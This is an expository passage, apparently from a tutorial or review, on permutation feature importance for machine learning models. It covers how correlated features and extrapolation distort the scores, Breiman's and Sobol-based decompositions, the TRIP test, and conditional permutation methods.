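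A ratio has the drawback of becoming very large when the baseline is small. In a run with newly trained forests, Burk and colleagues report a baseline loss of 0.0695 for one forest, and a single shuffle of $x_1$ raised the loss to 6.46, a difference of 6.39 and a ratio of 93. For the ideal model, the difference is 8 and the ratio is 201. The two models depend on $x_1$ to a fairly similar degree, but the ideal model's ratio is more than twice as large, mainly because its baseline is smaller. An analyst who reports a ratio should therefore also report the baseline.

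The difference can also be negative, or the ratio less than 1. For a worthless feature, this is usually due to chance. It can also mean that the model has learned a relationship backwards, for example by treating a feature as raising the target when it lowers it. The linear formula gives a negative score in that case because $b$ and $\beta$ have opposite signs. Fisher and colleagues point out that in many such cases, another model predicts at least as well without relying on the feature at all.

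### How many shuffles

The score varies from one shuffle to the next. For the forest just described, another shuffle of $x_1$ gave 6.61 instead of 6.39. Averaging over ten shuffles, as Burk and colleagues did for the random forest's scores in the table, removes most of this variation. Extra shuffles matter most for small test sets and for features with nearly equal scores. They can't correct for an unusual set of test rows or an unlucky training run.

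Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness of shuffling altogether. They combine each row's target and other features with the shuffled feature's value from every other row, and average the loss over all $n(n-1)$ combinations:

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k \neq i}\ell\big(y_k, f(x_{ij}, x_{k,-j})\big)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is row $i$'s value of feature $j$, and $x_{k,-j}$ is row $k$'s values of all the other features. In the four-row example, the formula gives 13.3, while the average over all shuffles is 10. The shuffle average is lower because an ordinary shuffle sometimes leaves a row with its own value, so its loss doesn't change. This multiplies the expected score by $(n-1)/n$. Leaving out the combinations that pair a row with its own value makes the estimate unbiased. The correction is large with four rows but only 0.1% with 1,000.

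For 1,000 rows, the full average takes 999,000 predictions per feature, compared with 10,000 for ten shuffles. Fisher and colleagues also describe a version that needs only about one prediction per row. It splits the rows into two halves and exchanges the feature's values between them. This estimate is also unbiased, but it varies more. The rows should be in random order first, because in a table sorted by date, for instance, the exchange would always combine early values with late rows.

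### Shuffling several columns together

Many models need categories as numbers. One-hot encoding, a common solution, turns a feature such as the season into four columns, with a 1 in the column for the row's season and a 0 in the others. If the analyst shuffles only the winter column, some rows will belong to two seasons and others to none. To score the season as a whole, the analyst shuffles all four columns together, so that each row receives a complete season from another row.

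The same approach works for related measurements, such as readings from one sensor or the values of one quantity on successive days. Molnar and colleagues recommend it when features are strongly correlated within groups but only weakly between them, because it preserves the relationships inside each group. It also makes large tables easier to read, though the results are useful only if the groups are meaningful to the reader. Molnar and colleagues give the example of the PhoneStudy, which used 1,821 features of smartphone behavior to predict personality traits. Researchers sorted these features into categories such as app use and music listening, and scored each category.

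A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a model correctly predicts $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Each feature scores 2 when shuffled alone, but the pair scores 7.2, twice the variance of their sum, when shuffled together. Shuffling one feature leaves the other to carry much of the same information into the prediction, whereas shuffling them together takes both values from another row, so they are wrong in the same direction.

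### Adding a noise feature for comparison

The scores depend on the loss and the data, so it isn't obvious how large a score must be to deserve attention. Some analysts add a column of random numbers before training and compare the other features' scores with its score. Cardot, Tichenor and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy*, trained a random forest on about 11,500 crystal structures to predict how much a material's X-ray emission depends on direction. They averaged each feature's score over repeated shuffles and divided it by the random column's score. They took a ratio of 5 to mean that a feature is five times as informative as noise.

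Dividing each feature's score by a noise column's score is unreliable. On held-out rows, a noise column's expected score is about zero, so the divisor may be tiny or even negative, and a different random column could change every result severalfold. It is safer to add several noise columns and check which features score clearly above all of them. The noise columns should resemble the real features. A random yes-or-no column is a poor comparison for a continuous measurement, because trees have many more ways to split a continuous feature.

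### Breiman's version for random forests

The version that became standard in random forest software scores each tree separately. It measures how much shuffling the feature changes the tree's loss on its out-of-bag rows, then averages these changes over all trees to get the raw importance.

The per-tree score describes the average tree rather than the whole forest. With squared error, if all trees predict the same row, their average loss equals the loss of the forest's prediction plus the variance of the trees' predictions around it. Shuffling a feature can increase both, so the per-tree score includes any increase in this variance, even though the forest averages much of it away. Fisher and colleagues instead shuffle the inputs to the complete model.

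The software can also report a scaled score, which divides the raw importance by its standard error across trees:

$$z_j = \frac{\bar d_j}{s_j / \sqrt{T}}$$

In this formula, $\bar d_j$ is the average difference over the $T$ trees and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The analyst can increase the scaled score by growing more trees, so it shouldn't be treated as a test statistic, although it looks like one. Going from 500 trees to 2,000 leaves $\bar d_j$ and $s_j$ about the same but doubles $z_j$, even though the data haven't changed. Scaling can also change the ranking, because a small effect that is similar in all trees can score higher than a larger one that varies. The raw score doesn't grow with the number of trees and is in units of loss, so it is usually better to report.

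### When the model predicts poorly

Using held-out rows prevents a worthless feature from looking important on average, but it can't correct for what the model failed to learn. The analyst should therefore check the baseline loss on both training and held-out rows before interpreting any score. Molnar and colleagues trained three models on data with a curved effect and an interaction between two features. A linear regression had a high error on both sets because it couldn't represent the relationship. A random forest had a low error on the training rows and a much higher one on the held-out rows, a sign of overfitting. A support vector machine had a low error on both, and its estimated effects were closest to the true ones.

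A model can predict well overall but fail on part of the data. The forest that Cardot and colleagues trained had an R² of 0.79 on the whole test set and 0.85 on the 415 test compounds that contain copper. On the 90 that contain scandium, its R² was only 0.01, so it did hardly better than guessing their average value every time. The importance scores for the whole dataset are therefore very weak evidence of which features matter in scandium compounds.

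### Why the scores don't add up

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. According to lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, shuffling either feature destroys the interaction, so each feature's score includes the whole interaction. In the two-coin example, each coin scores 50 percentage points. The two scores add up to 100, but shuffling both coins together still raises the error rate to only 50%.

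Most models combine interactions with separate effects. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this exactly. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error by 2 through its separate effect and by 2 through the interaction. The same is true of $x_2$, so each feature scores 4. Shuffling both together raises the error by only 6, because both individual scores include the interaction. With an interaction among three features, all three scores would include it in full.

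For this reason, it is misleading to divide the scores by their sum and present them as percentages of the model's performance. A high score also doesn't show whether a feature is useful alone or only in combination with others. For independent features, the analyst can find out by shuffling two features together and comparing the joint score with the sum of their separate scores. In the example, the separate scores add up to 2 more than the joint score, and this difference is the importance of the interaction. Molnar and colleagues also mention the H-statistic, which measures how far the average prediction for two features departs from the sum of their separate effects. With many features, checking every pair takes a lot of computation, and it can still miss interactions among three or more.

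### How it differs from impurity-based importance

Random forest software often offers a second kind of importance, computed from the splits made during training. The training algorithm chooses each split in a tree to make the targets within the two resulting groups as similar as possible. Impurity measures how mixed the targets in a group are, and for a numerical target it is usually their variance. Impurity-based importance adds up the reductions in impurity from all splits that use a feature, giving more weight to splits with more rows, and averages the result over the trees.

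This measure takes almost no extra time because training already computes the reductions. But it exists only for tree-based models, and it relies on training rows. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that the measure can credit features that don't help to predict unseen data. Every split that looks useful adds to its feature's total, even if it only fits a chance pattern, and no split subtracts from it. A noise feature that a tree uses therefore always gets a positive score.

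Impurity-based importance also favors features with many different values, because they give a tree more chances to find a split that looks good by luck. With 120 rows, as in the 2007 simulations by Strobl and colleagues, a yes-or-no feature allows one split of the full dataset. A continuous feature allows up to 119, and a feature with 20 categories can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways. Hooker and Mentch cite that study for this bias, and Cardot and colleagues gave the bias as a reason for choosing permutation importance.

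The scikit-learn page adds that permutation importance has no such bias, which is true of a worthless feature's average score. But trees still prefer to split on features with many values, so the permutation scores of those features vary more from one dataset to the next, as they did in the 2007 simulations.

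## Why scores mislead when features depend on one another

Permutation importance uses rows created by shuffling, whereas impurity-based importance, despite its biases, uses only real rows. When features depend on one another, many of the shuffled rows combine values that never occur together. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who finished high school before they were born. If a model uses both year of birth and year of graduation, shuffling either column forces it to make predictions for such people, and the importance score depends partly on those predictions.

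Extrapolation means prediction at feature combinations far from any training data. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) describes it as straightforward in parametric models and challenging in non-parametric ones. A linear regression applies the same weighted sum everywhere, so if the true relation has that form, the sum is also right where there are no data. A random forest has no such formula to apply beyond its training data.

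Checking each column's range doesn't reveal the unrealistic combinations that shuffling creates, because every shuffled value is still ordinary for its own column. Suppose two features are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they depend on each other the way two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 do (a Gaussian copula). Their values differ by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.3% of real rows, but in 25% of rows after one feature is shuffled.

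### What models predict where they have no data

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) studied two features of this kind in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an extended version of *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The target was $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $x_2$ had no effect. They trained random forests on 100 simulated datasets of 200 rows each. The forests' predictions followed $x_1$ close to the diagonal, where the data lay, but changed with both features in the two empty corners.

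This happens because a tree cuts the whole square, including its empty corners, into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training rows in each one. The corner where $x_1$ is 0.1 and $x_2$ is 0.9 has no training rows, so a rectangle that covers it must stretch as far as the diagonal to contain any. If the tree split mainly on $x_1$, the rectangle is tall and narrow, and it reaches down to rows where both features are near 0.1. If the tree split mainly on $x_2$, the rectangle is flat and wide, and it reaches across to rows where both are near 0.9. Trees often split on $x_2$ because it can stand in for $x_1$, as in the four-feature example.

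In a row where both features and the target are 0.1, the shuffle might change $x_2$ to 0.9. The right prediction is still 0.1, but if half the trees predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the forest predicts 0.5. The squared error rises from zero to 0.16, nearly twice the target's total variance, and rows like this give a useless feature a positive score.

Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. They suspect the cause is similar to what makes high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of their data. Squared error increases with deviations in either direction, so this variation raises a feature's score even if the networks are right on average.

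### A simulation with ten known coefficients

To see how far extrapolation can distort a ranking, Hooker and colleagues simulated a target with ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 0.1. All features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had a copula correlation of 0 or 0.9. Hooker and colleagues generated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows for each correlation. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance on the training rows. For the forests, they also computed Breiman's out-of-bag version.

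By the formula $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, a perfect model would give $x_1$ to $x_5$ a score of 0.167 each, $x_9$ a score of 0.24 and $x_{10}$ a score of 0.375, whatever the correlation. With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$. The linear regression still ranked them correctly.

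Empty corners only partly explain why both correlated features rise, since both have real effects here. Hooker and colleagues add that trees split on these two features more often. When $x_1$ increases by 1 in these data, $x_2$ increases by about 0.9 on average, so the target increases by about 1.9. A split on $x_1$ therefore separates high targets from low ones much better than a split on $x_3$, although both features have the same coefficient.

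The forest's ranking partly reflects marginal association, which is how strongly each feature is related to the target on its own. Used alone, $x_1$ explains about 0.30 of the target's variance, compared with 0.19 for $x_{10}$, because $x_1$ also carries most of the information in $x_2$. The correlated pair therefore comes first by marginal association, but it comes near the bottom by conditional association. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that at a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional importance of $x_1$ drops from 0.167 to 0.033, which is less than the 0.042 for $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. How far the forest's ranking moves towards marginal association depends on the training procedure and the sample size, so the ranking doesn't measure either kind of association.

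Hooker and colleagues also varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 rows, this time with coefficients of 0.8 for $x_1$ and $x_2$. In small samples, even modest correlation made the pair look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which had larger coefficients. With more data, this error disappeared for weak correlations but only shrank for strong ones. On a scale from 1 (least important) to 10 (most important), the pair's average rank never fell below 5, whereas the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

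These errors matter most when an analyst uses the ranking to discard features. Backward elimination repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked feature and retrains the model. It can keep both features in a correlated pair while removing others that have larger effects.

The result for neural networks is less robust than for forests. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with other software and scored the models on new data, the forests' scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were again inflated, but the networks' scores were about the same as when the features were independent. These networks had an R² of about 0.99 on new data, against 0.85 for the forests. A network that has learned something close to the true weighted sum can also predict well in the empty corners, but the training data don't guarantee that it will.

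A linear regression is safe in this simulation because its form matches the true relationship. Borgonovo and colleagues also used the Boston Housing data, which describe house values in 506 districts with 13 features. They trained a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of features, and it predicted well, with a test R² of 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the model's squared error by about 220, although the target's variance was 84. When they shuffled in a way that largely preserved the relations between features, that feature's score fell to 0.72, and the crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. Products of features can become enormous at combinations that don't occur in the data. The test rows don't contain those combinations either, so the model can still predict them well.

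On the same housing data, the random forest's scores changed much less. Trees can't predict a value outside the range of their training targets, which limits how wrong their predictions can be. A forest's scores therefore tend to be moderately inflated, while models with product or polynomial terms can produce scores that are wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Useless features that cancel out

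An example with exact duplicates shows that a feature can get a high score even if it carries no information about the target and the model is as good as possible. Let $x_1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ in every row, and let the target $y$ have mean 0 and be independent of both. The model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2.$$

On every real row, the model predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction under squared error. Its loss is $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$. After a shuffle, $x_1$ has a value $x_1'$ from another row, so the prediction is $x_1' - x_2$. This is the difference between two independent values with variance 1, so its variance is 2. Because it is also independent of $y$, the loss becomes

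$$\mathbb{E}[(y - (x_1' - x_2))^2] = \mathbb{E}[y^2] + 2.$$

The permutation importance of $x_1$ is therefore 2. The model $10(x_1 - x_2)$ makes the same predictions on every row that can occur, but under it $x_1$ scores 200. No amount of data could show which model is better, so the size of the score is arbitrary. If the analyst instead redraws $x_1$ from its distribution given $x_2$, the value of $x_1$ does not change and its score is zero.

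Near-duplicate features cause the same trouble in ordinary regressions. Suppose two features with variance 1 have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.99, and the target is pure noise with variance 1. Least squares on 100 rows tends to give them fairly large coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ with opposite signs, because their contributions nearly cancel in every real row. On new rows, the loss is $1 + b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2\rho b_1 b_2$ before shuffling one feature and $1 + b_1^2 + b_2^2$ after. The difference, $-2\rho b_1 b_2$, is the feature's score, and it averages about 1 over many training samples.

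Shuffling a worthless feature thus roughly doubles the loss, even on held-out rows. If the features were independent, a worthless feature's expected score on held-out rows would be zero. Hooker and colleagues' regressions did not have this problem because they had 2,000 rows, little noise and a weaker correlation, which together made the coefficient estimates precise.

### The three parts of a forest's score

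Even with better models and more data, which can reduce extrapolation errors, permutation importance doesn't measure unique information. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) proved this by working out what the forest scores approach as the number of rows grows. MDA, short for mean decrease accuracy, is another name for permutation importance in forests. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, so a large enough forest eventually predicts correctly everywhere and extrapolation no longer causes errors.

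Let $m$ again be the best predictor under squared error, and let $X_j'$ be the shuffled value of feature $j$. In the limit, the score is the average squared change in the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[(m(X_j, X_{-j}) - m(X_j', X_{-j}))^2]$$

Now hold the other features $X_{-j}$ fixed. The real value $X_j$ comes from its conditional distribution, the shuffled value $X_j'$ comes from the marginal one, and the two are independent. The average squared difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. Averaging over the other features gives three terms:

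1. $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(m(X_j, X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j})]$, the total Sobol index, which is the variance that only feature $j$ can explain.
2. $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(m(X_j', X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j})]$, which Bénard and colleagues call the marginal total Sobol index. It is the same variance computed as if feature $j$ were independent of the others.
3. $\mathbb{E}[(\mathbb{E}[m(X_j, X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j}] - \mathbb{E}[m(X_j', X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j}])^2]$, which measures how far the shuffle moves the average prediction for rows with the same other features.

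Bénard and colleagues see no clear interpretation for the third term. When the features are independent, the third term is zero and the first two are equal, so the score is twice the total Sobol index. The table gives the terms for $x_1$ in two simple cases, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Best predictor | Correlation | Total Sobol index | Marginal index | Shift in the average | Permutation importance |
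|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 |

For the sum, the score stays at 2 because the third term grows by as much as the total Sobol index shrinks. An analyst who reads half the score as unique information would get 1 instead of 0.19. For the product, the correlation raises the score from 2 to 3.62, although the unique information has fallen by the same 81%. This inflation occurs even in a model that is correct everywhere, and an extrapolating model adds its own errors.

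The score also depends on the software. Scikit-learn scores the whole forest on test rows, and Breiman's version scores each tree on its out-of-bag rows, but both approach the sum of all three terms. The R package randomForestSRC also offers a version that shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. With many trees, this averages over the shuffled values, and the second term vanishes. For $x_1 + x_2$, that version gives 1 instead of 2. When features are correlated, the versions can rank them differently, because the second term's share of the score varies between features.

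Bénard and colleagues evaluate permutation importance for two purposes. They consider only the total Sobol index relevant for choosing a small set of features that predicts well, and the other two terms can keep redundant features in that set. They find permutation importance quite suitable for ranking every influential feature for experts to study, provided the features' effects add up. In that case, a feature's score depends only on its own effect and is not reduced by correlation with other features. This reasoning no longer holds when dependent features interact.

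### Why correlation both raises and lowers scores

Some researchers have found that correlation between features inflates permutation scores, and others that it lowers them. These findings seem to conflict largely because the researchers held different things constant. Hooker and colleagues kept the coefficients fixed while they raised the correlation. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, the source of the formula for additive models, also considers the case where each feature's covariance with the target stays fixed instead.

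Suppose $p$ features have variance 1, every pair has the correlation $c$, and each feature has the covariance $\tau$ with the target. The best linear model then gives each of them the coefficient

$$\beta = \frac{\tau}{1 + (p-1)c},$$

and each scores $2\beta^2$. With two features and a covariance of 0.7, the score is 0.98 if the features are independent and 0.27 if their correlation is 0.9. With ten features at that correlation, each scores only 0.012, although each is as informative on its own as before. The model divides its reliance among substitutes, and since the score depends on the square of the coefficient, a feature with a tenth of the weight gets a hundredth of the score.

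This dilution happens during training, before any shuffling, and extrapolation then pushes scores in the opposite direction. Both can affect the same model. For example, in the forest that Burk and colleagues trained, the useful $x_1$ scored too low, and the useless $x_2$, which was correlated with it, scored too high.

The 2008 study by Strobl and colleagues and the 2010 study by Nicodemus and colleagues emphasized inflation because they looked at features correlated with influential ones, and such features receive credit for the influential features' effects. Nicodemus and colleagues also found that correlation did not bias a forest's unscaled scores when no feature carried any information. In a forest, unlike in the regression with two near-duplicates of pure noise, a feature gains from correlation only when it is correlated with an informative feature. Nicodemus and colleagues left open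 whether the extra credit is an error. In genetics, for instance, a high score for a marker that is merely close to the functional variant can help researchers find the variant.

A feature with many close substitutes may score far too low, while a weak feature next to a strong one may score too high, so an analyst can't correct the scores by marking down every correlated feature. Scoring a group of substitutes together, as with one-hot columns, keeps them from diluting one another's scores.

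### Whether behavior on impossible rows should count

An auditor might reply that the score of 2 in the cancelling example is correct, because the model $x_1 - x_2$ does use $x_1$ and its predictions would go wrong if the two features ever differed. If the audit concerns what this model relies on, its behavior on inputs unlike the data is relevant.

Researchers have argued over the same point for Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. Computing them requires the model's average prediction when only some features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, much as a shuffle does. The conditional version draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost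 every use, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional version evaluates the model at points where data never occur.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They first used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on a lending website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In a second experiment, they took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking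 recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit among correlated genes, while the model had picked out only a few from each correlated group.

The loan result follows almost directly from the design. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how far the risk score moves when the feature is set to its average. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay the same. The gene result depended partly on the model. When Chen and colleagues used a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, the interventional ranking also improved.

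The strongest objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can credit a feature the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. When the two features are correlated, $x_2$ still gets some of the credit because it helps to predict $x_1$. The objection doesn't apply to conditional importance based on the loss. Whether the analyst shuffles $x_2$ or redraws it conditional on $x_1$, the model's predictions stay the same, so $x_2$ scores zero. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer unrestricted shuffling.

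Unrestricted shuffling is easier to defend when features that usually agree can disagree in practice. Suppose a model controls a furnace using two thermometers. If one breaks and returns readings unrelated to the temperature, the model receives rows much like the shuffled ones, and permutation importance estimates the model's loss of accuracy. The same reasoning applies to data-entry errors, or to applicants who can falsify one answer but not the others.

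The defense is weak, even in an audit, when shuffling creates combinations that can't occur. The loss compares a prediction with a true target, but an impossible row, such as one with a graduation date before the birth date, has no true income. The shuffled row keeps the income of the real person it came from, so the score includes errors that the model could never make in use. An auditor who wants to know how the model behaves at strange inputs can examine those predictions directly, without mixing the result into a measure of accuracy.

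The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the application, and they explicitly exclude audits of a fixed model. They criticize analysts who treat a forest's scores as estimates of the scores the true relation would give, as researchers do when they draw scientific conclusions from them.

### Detecting the problem in a dataset

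The first step is to find out which features depend on the others. A table of correlations shows some of these dependencies, but it misses curved relations and features that depend on several others at once. A better check is to train a model that predicts each feature from the rest. A feature that the others predict well on held-out rows is at risk of a misleading score. If no feature is predictable, shuffling probably creates few unusual rows.

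Features can depend on one another without the model extrapolating badly, so the next step is to look at the model's predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions before and after the shuffle. For the housing regression, the shuffled predictions had a long, heavy tail that nearly disappeared when they restricted the shuffle. While computing SHAP values for one house valued at 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), they also found a prediction of about −1,000. A forest can extrapolate badly without making impossible predictions like this, because its predictions always stay within the range of the training targets.

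Foote and Krizanc (2025) offer a formal test for forests called TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation).

1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data before training the forest. This baseline column is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle one feature. For every row, find the training rows that share its final group in each tree, and average their distances from the row. The forest bases its prediction on these training rows, so a large distance means that it is extrapolating.
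3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
4. Subtract the baseline distance from the feature's distance in each row, and average the differences.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within rows many times, recomputing the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the real one.

A small p-value means that shuffling the feature moves rows further from the training data than shuffling an independent column does. Foote and Krizanc first tried the test on 500 simulated rows with eight features of equal coefficients. Two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test gave similar results for two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. A table of correlations would have missed this pair, because their correlation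 is zero even though each almost determines the other.

Another simulation had two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features. With a correlation of 0.75 in both blocks, permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. The test flagged all six correlated features. When Foote and Krizanc lowered the correlation in one block to 0.25, most p-values in that block were between about 0.3 and 0.75, and the scores there were only slightly inflated. On a real dataset of 178 wines with 13 chemical and physical measurements, the p-values were lowest for the features whose permutation and conditional importance differed most, such as proline and alcohol.

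These results show that the test detects dependence that matters to a forest, but not how much of the gap comes from extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the truth, yet permutation and conditional scores differ even for a perfect model. With a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.75, the permutation score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.875. A small p-value is therefore a good reason to compute a conditional score too, but it doesn't show that the permutation score is wrong for every purpose. The p-value also depends on the number of rows, so a trivial difference in distance can be statistically significant in a large dataset. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed threshold of 0.05.

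The test is worse at detecting dependence when there are many features, because distances between rows become nearly equal and moving one value hardly changes them. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. A high p-value in such data therefore doesn't show that a feature is independent of the others.

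Their workaround is to combine the features into a few sparse components, each a weighted sum of a limited set of columns, and test those instead. For 150 simulated features in six correlated blocks, this produced six components with high p-values, and their permutation and conditional importance largely agreed. They then reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. Three of these had lower p-values than the rest, larger gaps between the two scores and stronger correlations with the other components. The evidence was weak because there were only 34 test rows, and the scores described combinations of genes rather than single genes.

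## Shuffling a feature conditionally on the others

An analyst can avoid most impossible rows by giving each row only values that are plausible in light of its other features. For someone born in 1990, the replacement year of graduation might be 2007 or 2009, but not 1985. The rise in the model's loss after such a replacement is the feature's conditional importance:

$$\text{CFI}_j = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f(X))]$$

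The formula is the same as for permutation importance, but the new value $\tilde X_j$ must come from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features $X_{-j}$, without using the row's target or its original value of $X_j$. This distribution is unknown, and a table with several continuous features rarely contains two rows that agree on all but one of them. The analyst therefore needs a conditional sampler, a procedure that estimates which values are plausible.

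A sampler needs only the features, so the analyst can also train it on rows that have no target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that this helps when targets are expensive to collect.

### Shuffling among similar rows

With a single categorical feature to hold fixed, no estimation is necessary. In the hospital example, the analyst could shuffle the complication rates only among hospitals whose patients are equally ill. For continuous features, Strobl and colleagues form groups of similar rows from the splits that a random forest has already learned:

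1. Compute a tree's loss on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Collect every value at which this tree splits one of the features to be held fixed. Extend each split across the whole dataset, so that the splits form a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle the feature under study among the out-of-bag rows within each cell.
4. Compute the tree's loss again, and average the increase over all trees.

The score depends heavily on the width of the cells. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, and a tree splits the second one only at zero. Within each half, the correlation is still 0.78, so shuffling the first feature there still creates unlikely pairs. If the first feature has a coefficient of 1 in a linear model, its score is 0.97, but its true conditional importance is 0.38.

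Cells can also be too small. A row that is alone in its cell keeps its own value, and with two rows per cell, half of the shuffles change nothing, which halves the expected score. Splitting three features at three points each makes 64 cells, but a tree trained on 200 rows has only about 70 out-of-bag rows, or about one per cell.

Strobl and colleagues tested the method on a target that depended on six of twelve features. The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent and had coefficients of the same sizes, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features. With conditional shuffling, the two correlated features with a coefficient of 5 scored about the same as their independent counterparts. The correlated features with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored too high,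 though by much less than with ordinary shuffling. Strobl and colleagues suspect that the remaining excess comes from the trees' preference for splitting on correlated features, which no way of shuffling can undo.

*Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) describes several faults in the software for this method. The program chose which features to hold fixed by testing their association with the feature under study. For two continuous features, the test could detect only linear relations, so it missed a feature that was the square of another. In large samples, it also detected trivial associations. Because the program chose one set of features for the whole forest, a small change in the data could alter every tree's cells.

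Their revised version chooses which features to hold fixed separately for each tree. It turns every feature into categories at the tree's split points, then applies a chi-squared test, which can detect any kind of association between categories. By default, it holds a feature fixed if the p-value is below 0.05, whereas the old default was 0.8. On data about 310 short protein sequences with 104 features, the new program was more than ten times as fast as the old one.

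If no feature passes this cutoff, the score is ordinary permutation importance, and loosening the cutoff makes it more conditional. In simulations, Debeer and Strobl found that loosening the cutoff beyond a p-value of 0.2 shrank the scores but did not change their pattern. They recommend comparing the pattern of scores at several cutoffs. This comparison is informative about the forest, but the score depends on the cutoff and, through the p-values, on the sample size, so it does not estimate a fixed property of the population. Debeer and Strobl also restrict its meaning to the fitted forest.

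The same idea works for models other than forests. According to Ewald and colleagues, Molnar and colleagues use trees to estimate how the features depend on one another. The analyst trains a decision tree to predict the feature under study from the others, then shuffles that feature within the tree's final groups. The trade-off between wide and narrow groups still applies.

### Shuffling the residuals of a regression

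A regression can replace the groups. It predicts the feature from the others, and the analyst shuffles only the part that it can't predict, known as the residual:

1. Train a regression $\hat\nu$ that predicts feature $j$ from all the other features.
2. In each row, subtract the prediction from the real value to get the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for the row that received it.
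5. Run the original model on the altered rows and subtract the baseline loss from the new loss.

In symbols, the new value for row $i$ is

$$\tilde x_{ij} = \hat\nu(x_{i,-j}) + \big(x_{kj} - \hat\nu(x_{k,-j})\big),$$

where $k$ is the row whose residual row $i$ received. Suppose a regression predicts weight from height and age. One person weighs 86 kg against a prediction of 80, and another weighs 57 kg against a prediction of 60. If they exchange residuals, their new weights are 77 kg and 66 kg, so the taller person is still the heavier one.

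Reyero Lobo and colleagues worked out when this gives the right distribution. The feature must equal a function of the others plus noise that is independent of them:

$$X_j = \nu(X_{-j}) + \varepsilon_j$$

If this condition holds and the regression approaches the true function $\nu$ as the data grow, the distribution of the new values approaches the true conditional distribution. Jointly normal features always satisfy the condition, and for them $\nu$ is a linear regression.

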